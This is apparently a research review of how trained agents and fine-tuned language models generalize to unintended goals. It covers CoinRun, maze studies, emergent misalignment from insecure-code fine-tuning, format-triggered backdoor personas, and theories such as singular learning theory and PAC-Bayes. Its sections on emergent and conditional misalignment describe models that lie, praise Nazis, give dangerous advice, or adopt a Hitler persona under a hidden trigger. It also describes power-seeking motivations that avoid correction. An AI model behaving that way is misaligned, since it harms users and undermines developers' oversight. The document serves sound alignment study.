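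Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to reach coins anywhere in a level. On Waterbirds, large networks could memorize the exceptions. Memorizing about 2,000 unusual CoinRun levels may be harder than learning to go to the coin, which could explain the difference, but nobody tested this. Langosco and colleagues also studied an agent that had learned to go to the top right corner of a maze instead of to a piece of cheese. They had to vary the cheese's position much more than the coin's before the agent stopped relying on location.

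An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes. To measure how often, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a simple policy that chooses at random among three rightward moves. This policy got the coin in 55.50% of test levels, and a normally trained agent got it in 59.13%. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

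Armstrong and colleagues then repaired the agent without giving it any new rewards. The agent explored 50 of the new levels, and a proprietary algorithm compared what the agent saw with the situations that had earned reward in training. The algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, which gave the agent one bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

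The behaviour was consistent across random seeds. Langosco and colleagues had foreseen this kind of failure, but they needed the test with the passable wall to find out which stand-in the agent followed.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that colour influenced its choice more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The agent saw a shrunken image of the maze, in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze that kept both objects visible and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

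The training of the first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the mazes they trained in. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several showed no preference and navigated the mazes just as well. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

The likely explanation is that the agent receives images as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. A yellow object shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find it through either. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. It can detect a green line, and it may then seem to care about shape. When the agents had to choose between a red and a green line on black backgrounds,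 they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preferences in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line.

The explanation is incomplete. A red line is visible in only one grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it to generalize in the same way. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and about half pursued the gem, a split the researchers could not explain. They also found rare outliers. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. A developer who tested a few dozen agents would probably have missed such a case.

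The seed could change what any one agent learned, so the outcome was partly arbitrary. The pattern across many agents was more regular, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek explained it only after seeing the results.

### Coherent preferences in situations training never covered

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They trained 298 agents in mazes, using, by their count, 190 unique training pipelines. Each pipeline had one or two stages. In each stage, the agent earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some stages also included a distractor object that did not affect the reward.

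They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The 24 objects combined four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never been training goals. Each agent attempted each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times.

Training had not required these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, as in the Elo ratings of chess players, so that a larger difference in scores means a more reliable preference. This is a form of the Boltzmann-rational model from inverse reinforcement learning. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time. The agents' behaviour in new situations could therefore be described fairly well as pursuing objects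 that they valued to different degrees.

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour, the reverse of what the earlier maze experiment had suggested. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Shape did not always outweigh colour, though. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds.

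Early goals also persisted. After training on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, an agent still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had not rewarded either. If the two goals shared a feature, the first stage could hinder later learning. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

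### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, the latent variables w, where the network itself has 4.8 million parameters. An object is a list φ of ten features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for the rest. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. When the object is the only one in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

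To simulate training, the model adjusts w in the direction that most increases the chance of reaching the goal. A penalty on overly predictable behaviour stops the adjustment when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is a constant. With no distractor, a completed stage changes w to

w + ((1/τ − v)/‖Sᵀφ‖²) · Sᵀφ.

The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface. Training projects w onto this surface, moving it to the nearest point, as gradient descent does in linear regression. A second stage projects the result onto another surface.

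Suppose that 1/τ is 2, all values start at zero, and the agent learns every feature equally fast without confusing any of them. Training then divides whatever value is missing equally between the goal's colour and its shape:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
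| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so training has to add only another 1. Red gets half of that, so crosses end up with half the value they would have had without the first stage. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal learning "blocking", and their work on it partly inspired Brown and Young.

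The real model has 57 fitted numbers, 55 of them in S, and uses the same ones for all 298 agents. With the fitted S and a start from zero, the model would assign about two thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's value to its shape. This difference matches the one between the two single-stage agents.

### How well the model predicts new kinds of training

The table compares the model with guessing and with two simplified versions, one that ignores the order of the stages and one that ignores every stage except the last. The numbers measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower is better.

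| Method | Pipelines left out of the fitting | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Only the last stage counted | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column is the hardest test, because the model was fitted only to agents trained in one stage and then had to predict the effect of a second. It did far better than guessing. The explanation for the colour preferences involved no such prediction about unseen kinds of training. The version of the model that ignores the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

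The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Fitting those values directly to each agent's observed choices gives a loss of 0.125, the lowest possible under this assumption. On the full dataset, latent policy gradients had a loss of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for equal probabilities, so they closed about 89% of the gap between equal probabilities and the lowest possible loss.

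Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one type of maze. They also trained each agent with a single seed, which is a limitation because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change a preference. The model uses only information about an agent's pipeline, so its success suggests that seeds were not the main influence on preferences in these mazes, but this result can't show how often retraining would reverse a particular preference. The method also needs many similar agents whose behaviour in new situations is already known. Nobody has fitted it to a system trained on goals that don't break down neatly into colours and shapes.

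### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model by training it further on a smaller dataset. Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code that users had not asked for, without warning them about the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and others named this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

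The insecure code is consistent with both a narrow trait, writing bad code, and a general one, behaving badly towards users. The studies measured these traits in answers to questions and did not test whether a model pursues a goal over many steps. But the ambiguity is like the one in CoinRun, and here training tended to produce the general trait. Researchers have since seen the same result after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The outcome was thus regular but unforeseen, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that its discoverers found it by accident.

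Anna Soligo and others (2026) compared the two solutions and concluded that training reaches general misalignment more easily. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this conclusion rested on measures of efficiency and stability. One plausible reason the general solution is easier to reach is that a narrow one must also tell, say, medical questions from all others and change the model's behaviour only on those. A preference for simple functions would then favour the general solution, even though developers would consider it much worse.

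Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They tried 29 schedules, according to the conference abstract, and none produced a model that learned the risky financial advice equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere. In most of their other experiments too, a lower loss on the training data went with more misalignment on unrelated questions. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and other changes to training might still lead to a narrow solution.

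Moral terms alone probably don't fully describe what these models learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Further training may partly erase a model's earlier safety training regardless of what the new data contain.

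The size of the effect also depends on details that have little to do with values. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely an artefact of differences in response length. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test questions substantially change the measured rate of misalignment.

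### Predicting where misalignment will appear

Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict, before fine-tuning, which prompts would later get harmful answers. They ran 822 prompts through the original model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

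That figure overstates how well distance predicts the result for a single prompt. Li and colleagues first averaged the results over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the network layer that gave the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. They had to fit their predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, whereas distance can be calculated from just the original model and the training data. Misalignment after fine-tuning is therefore partly predictable, at least in how it differs between ordinary questions. But when Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a prompt, how harmful the answers were could change considerably,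 and distance no longer predicted the change.

The researchers also argue against the popular idea that fine-tuning gives the model a generally evil character. When they instructed four models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, distance had no consistent relationship with harmfulness. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own pattern of activations associated with misalignment lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Instead removing the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%, so the two datasets had evidently changed the model in different ways.

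### When the training data do separate the two traits

A dataset containing only insecure code is consistent with both a model that misbehaves everywhere and one that misbehaves only when programming. Adding ordinary helpful conversations helps distinguish the two, much as randomly placing the coins did for the possible goals in CoinRun. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with such conversations in various proportions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

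But the models had learned to misbehave under certain conditions. When an instruction asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the coding data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on a mix with only 20% insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with that instruction, about ten times as often as without it.

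The conditions that trigger a learned behaviour can also be broader than those in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which involved fish, and only the fish recipes contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The data separated fish recipes from other recipes but left open whether the harmful behaviour should extend to other situations involving fish or the sea.

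*Conditional misalignment* also corrected an earlier result. Models trained on insecure code for teaching had seemed safe, but when Dubiński and colleagues put test questions in a similar teaching context, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o rarely did. By then it was fairly predictable that misbehaviour would return in contexts resembling the training data, because the original study had already found more of it in coding contexts. It was hard to predict how strong the effect would be on a given question. For some questions, adding more insecure code to the training mix made misaligned answers less common.

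In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. The model behaved normally until a question used that format, when it could adopt Hitler's persona and give broadly misaligned answers. None of the 90 answers mentioned Hitler's crimes, but the data was built to suggest his persona and regularly produced it.

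Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They hoped the model would associate the strange answers with the instruction and behave normally without it. This worked for nine of ten seeds. With the instruction present, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. When instructed instead to be funny when roleplaying, some of them never called themselves Hitler and others did in up to 90% of their answers, although their training differed only in the seed.

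## What would a theory of learned goals need in order to predict real training?

Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences from its training history with latent policy gradients, but only after fitting the method to many similar agents whose preferences they already knew. A general theory would have to make such predictions for new kinds of systems. The failure of the classical bounds suggests four requirements:

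- The theory must take account of both the training data and the training method. As Liu and colleagues found, even the starting weights can strongly affect how well a network generalizes.
- It must give different answers for training runs that turn out differently. If the runs differ only in the random seed, it should give a probability for each outcome.
- It must produce numbers that could turn out to be wrong. A bound of 19 on the generalization gap can never fail, and neither can the statement that training may produce a bad agent. A forecast that 30% of retrained robots will pick red apples can.
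- It must cover situations that training did not include.

No theory yet meets all four requirements for ordinary deep networks, but some recent work meets some of them or avoids the need for them.

### Training against the worst case

Developers who want a guarantee could change the training objective so that an agent with the wrong goal cannot score well. They may then not need to forecast which goal training favours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this approach in environments with many levels, such as individual mazes. In one of their examples, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. Reaching the cheese is the true goal, and reaching the corner is a proxy goal.

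Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the true goal that is more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Real training only comes close to the maximum, so the theorem allows it to produce any policy within ε of the best average. If the share α of distinguishing levels is at most ε, one of the allowed policies pursues the proxy everywhere. Because returns lie between 0 and 1, this policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level. It loses nothing on the other levels, so its average loss is at most α.

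For example, if 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best return may therefore produce this mouse. If 90% of later mazes are distinguishing with C = 0.5, the mouse's average return can fall more than 0.45 below the best.

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best attainable return minus the return the policy gets. An adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the learner tries to minimize that regret. In the basic version of the theorem, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels it meets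 later. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret above 0.5 on some mazes, so it is excluded unless ε is also above 0.5.

This guarantee holds however likely training is to produce each goal, so it needs no counting argument. But the adversary must seek high regret rather than just low return. An adversary seeking low return could choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach. Every policy does equally badly in those mazes, so the mouse learns nothing about the true goal from them.

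Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly there. For the fruit-picking robot, this would mean planting or simulating trees whose ripe apples are green. The guarantee then covers situations that were rare or absent in the original training distribution, but only if the adversary can produce them. The guarantee would not help the engineer who cannot find subtle bugs in code, because the reward would be wrong on the examples that distinguish honest answers from approved ones.

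### How well the approximate methods worked

Existing methods only approximate the minimax objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several of them in three grid worlds. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese was on a dish, but the dish could also appear elsewhere. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would therefore waste time at test collecting too many.

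With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods train more often on a stored set of levels where the agent seems to have high regret. In the corner maze, all of them prevented proxy pursuit when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also edits levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it prevented proxy pursuit in all three worlds at every positive share they tested, down to 0.001%.

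Outside such simple worlds, nobody can calculate the best return exactly, so the practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. In the key maze, agents rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so their regret there looked smaller than it was. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also has to find distinguishing levels. The edits in the main experiments could not create them, so these methods could not help when the share of such levels was zero. In a further experiment, edits that could create them prevented goal misgeneralization even then.

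The theorem guarantees good behaviour if training brings worst-case regret close to its minimum, but developers cannot use it to determine whether their training has done so. The theorems also do not predict the thresholds for ordinary training, which were about 10% in one maze and 1% in another. The condition that α is at most ε would give a threshold only if someone knew in advance how close training would get to the best return, and even then it would show only that failure is possible below the threshold.

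### Singular learning theory: accuracy against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, tries to describe how a learner selects among solutions. It applies mainly to Bayesian learners. Such a learner starts with a prior probability distribution over a network's weights and updates it as data arrive, which gives a posterior distribution. The posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe's formula for it, leaving out smaller terms, is

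F ≈ n·L + λ·ln n.

Here n is the number of training examples, and L is the average loss at the region's best point. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. Roughly, we cannot use n examples to distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than 1/n. The volume of weights within 1/n of the region's lowest loss shrinks as n to the power −λ, so its negative logarithm is λ·ln n. Broad basins have a low λ. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but it can be much lower in a neural network, where many changes to the weights leave the function the same.

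Suppose a network learns which apples to pick in an orchard where a few trees bear apples that stay green when ripe. A solution based on colour has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 10. A solution based on ripeness is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.04 and a coefficient of 20.

| Training examples | Free energy, colour | Free energy, ripeness | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
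| 1,000 | 119.1 | 178.2 | Colour, by more than 10^25 to 1 |
| 8,000 | 489.9 | 499.7 | Colour, by about 19,000 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 592.1 | 584.2 | Ripeness, by about 2,700 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 5,115 | 4,230 | Ripeness, by more than 10^384 to 1 |

The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, where n/ln n equals the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in loss. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy.

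In the original orchard, where every ripe apple was red, both solutions fit perfectly, so their losses are equal. By the same formula, the odds in favour of colour are n to the power 10, which keeps growing with more data. If an unintended goal is compatible with training and has the lower coefficient, more examples from the same orchard make a Bayesian learner more likely to learn it.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI alignment, which it defines as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. Developers shape a model's behaviour mostly through its training data. Even if the intended behaviour is the only one that fits the data best, training may find, and perhaps keep, a simpler behaviour that fits slightly less well. For example, thousands of pages of instructions may leave room for shortcuts that comply with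 them on most training inputs. The paper adds that compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make this worse, because compression tends to give up accuracy for simplicity.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Carroll and others' study of small transformers as evidence that the theory carries over to ordinary training. During training, these models first approached a simple solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. A Bayesian learner would adopt the two solutions in this order as it saw more data. The simpler solution was the better one here, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

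### Stages of learning in an agent

Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because an agent's own actions affect the data it learns from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to this case by replacing loss with regret. The proof requires that no attempt can earn more than the optimal expected return from its starting point. This holds if the outcome of every action is certain and the network can represent an optimal policy.

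They tested the theory in a simplified version of the corner maze, an open grid of 11 by 11 squares that is small enough to calculate an agent's regret exactly. The cheese was placed in the corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Agents typically went through three stages. They first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next they went straight to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path. Finally they went to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated learning coefficient rose. Across 25 agents, the coefficient averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages.

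Stopping training in the second stage would have produced a capable agent with the wrong goal. On this account, goal misgeneralization can be a temporary stage that ends once the agent has enough data, provided the data distinguish the two goals. When the cheese was in the corner in every episode, agents learned to seek the corner, and nothing in the data favored seeking the cheese instead.

The theory correctly predicted that learning would go through stages of falling regret and rising complexity, but it does not yet predict the training step at which an agent will change its behaviour. Agents skipped the second stage when the discount factor was 0.99 instead of 0.98. Elliott and colleagues write that the relationship between their idealized learner and gradient descent is still an open problem.

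### Objections to the learning coefficient

Part of that problem is that gradient descent has to move through the space of weights to reach a solution, while a Bayesian posterior covers every region at once. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that the two are still related. Under reasonable settings, the distribution of weights that stochastic gradient descent settles into locally, if it settles at all, is close to a modified Bayesian posterior that accounts for which weights training can reach. Liu and colleagues' results with bad starting points suggest that limits on which weights training can reach can matter a great deal.

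The theory also assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. The widely used ReLU activation is not analytic because it has a sharp corner at zero. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that networks with non-analytic activations would require a separate theory.

Joar Skalse, who also worked on the theorems about inverse reinforcement learning, is less worried about these differences. In *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023), Skalse objects that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. The example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials:

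f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1). Many settings of this model's parameters produce x⁴, because each of the other terms vanishes if any one of its factors is zero. Skalse concludes that the model is biased towards x⁴, even though most people would call the constant function simpler.

One commenter disputed the calculation and argued that the constant has the lower coefficient. The coefficient measures how hard it is to represent a function with a particular model's parameters. Another commenter, who defended the theory, accepted that someone could build a model in which the coefficient does not match ordinary simplicity, and that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks do well on natural data. Skalse in turn accepted that low coefficients probably do go with simplicity in neural networks.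 The dispute matters for goals because the coefficient of "pick ripe apples" has to be worked out from the network and the data, and nobody can infer it from how simple the goal sounds.

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the theory also fails for some Bayesian learners, such as a network that learns modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). For that network, mean field theory gave exact predictions that experiments confirmed.

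Singular learning theory does take the data and the architecture into account, and its formula gives numbers that experiments could contradict. However, Elliott and colleagues estimated the coefficients from networks that had already reached each stage. Predicting the outcome of training would require knowing the coefficients of the competing solutions before training starts, and having a way to tell what each solution would do in new situations.

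### A prior over goals

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds suggest another possibility, which is to give each goal g a weight P(g) before training. Suppose that pursuing g would have led to the right action in all n independently drawn training situations. Let its error be the probability that pursuing it leads to a wrong action in a new situation from the same distribution. If the weights add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every such goal satisfies

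error ≤ (ln(1/P(g)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a goal that takes 20 bits to describe, with P(g) = 2^−20, 10,000 situations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0017. An agent that pursues this goal will therefore act wrongly in at most about 0.2% of new situations of the same kind. The bound holds even if P(g) poorly predicts which goals training produces.

But the goals of picking ripe apples and picking red apples both give zero error in the first orchard. The bound holds for both, so it does not help predict what the robot will do in the second.

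The weights could instead be used to forecast which goal training will produce. But if the training record fits two goals equally well, it leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. If the prior makes red apples ten times as likely a goal as ripe ones, they are still ten times as likely after a million trees, so the forecast is only as good as the prior. Researchers could estimate a prior from many training runs, testing each agent in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour, and then check it on further runs. Its predictions could turn out to be wrong, as the third requirement demands, but there would be little reason to trust them for a very different system.

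A formal theory of this kind is still only a possibility. Related work puts its priors on policies or weights. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) notes that a prior can draw on earlier tasks, which tightens the bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers language models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Its prior favours changes to the pretrained weights that have short descriptions, since the old model and the change are enough to reconstruct the new model. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to learning from human feedback. The bounds in these papers limit errors or lost reward on the distribution that supplied the data, so they would not distinguish between the two apple-picking goals either.

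*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, offers an informal prior over goals. It predicts that a motivation will gain influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. Several motivations can meet this condition equally well, including seeking reward for its own sake, seeking long-term power, and a mix of narrower drives. The essay then adjusts for what it calls implicit priors, such as habits from pretraining and a preference for simple or fast computations, and compares the result to a Bayesian posterior.

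The essay also describes a test that could separate some of these motivations, in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for harmful behaviour. An AI that seeks reward would accept, while one that seeks influence after training would refuse in order to avoid correction. But the essay gives no numerical weights, and it acknowledges that the model will be of little use if each step of training depends heavily on what the AI has already learned. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out many concrete ways motivations can arise.

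### Sampling requirements instead of goals

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) avoid listing goals by describing what developers want as a large collection of requirements. Each has its own measure of loss, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary roads and another might cover hazards. Better performance on ordinary roads can't make up for failing the hazard requirement, however rare hazards are in normal driving.

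Suppose developers train a system on some requirements, with losses between 0 and 1, then test it on 120 new requirements drawn from the same source, using 35 fresh examples of each. If the system's average loss exceeds the passing threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements in the source, it has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This bound holds for any network size or training method because the system is fixed before the test.

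This test can cover cases outside the original training distribution, but only those included in the requirements. If no requirement covers ripe apples that stay green, passing all 120 tests doesn't show that the system handles them correctly. The test also applies only to a finished system, so it doesn't predict what training will produce. Predicting that would require knowing how many training requirements would make success on new ones likely. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can answer this in simple cases, such as a finite class of functions with exactly known losses, using the same union bound that gave 19 for the Inception network. They leave the general question open and note that even in ordinary learning, the available bounds are often too loose to explain how well neural networks generalize.
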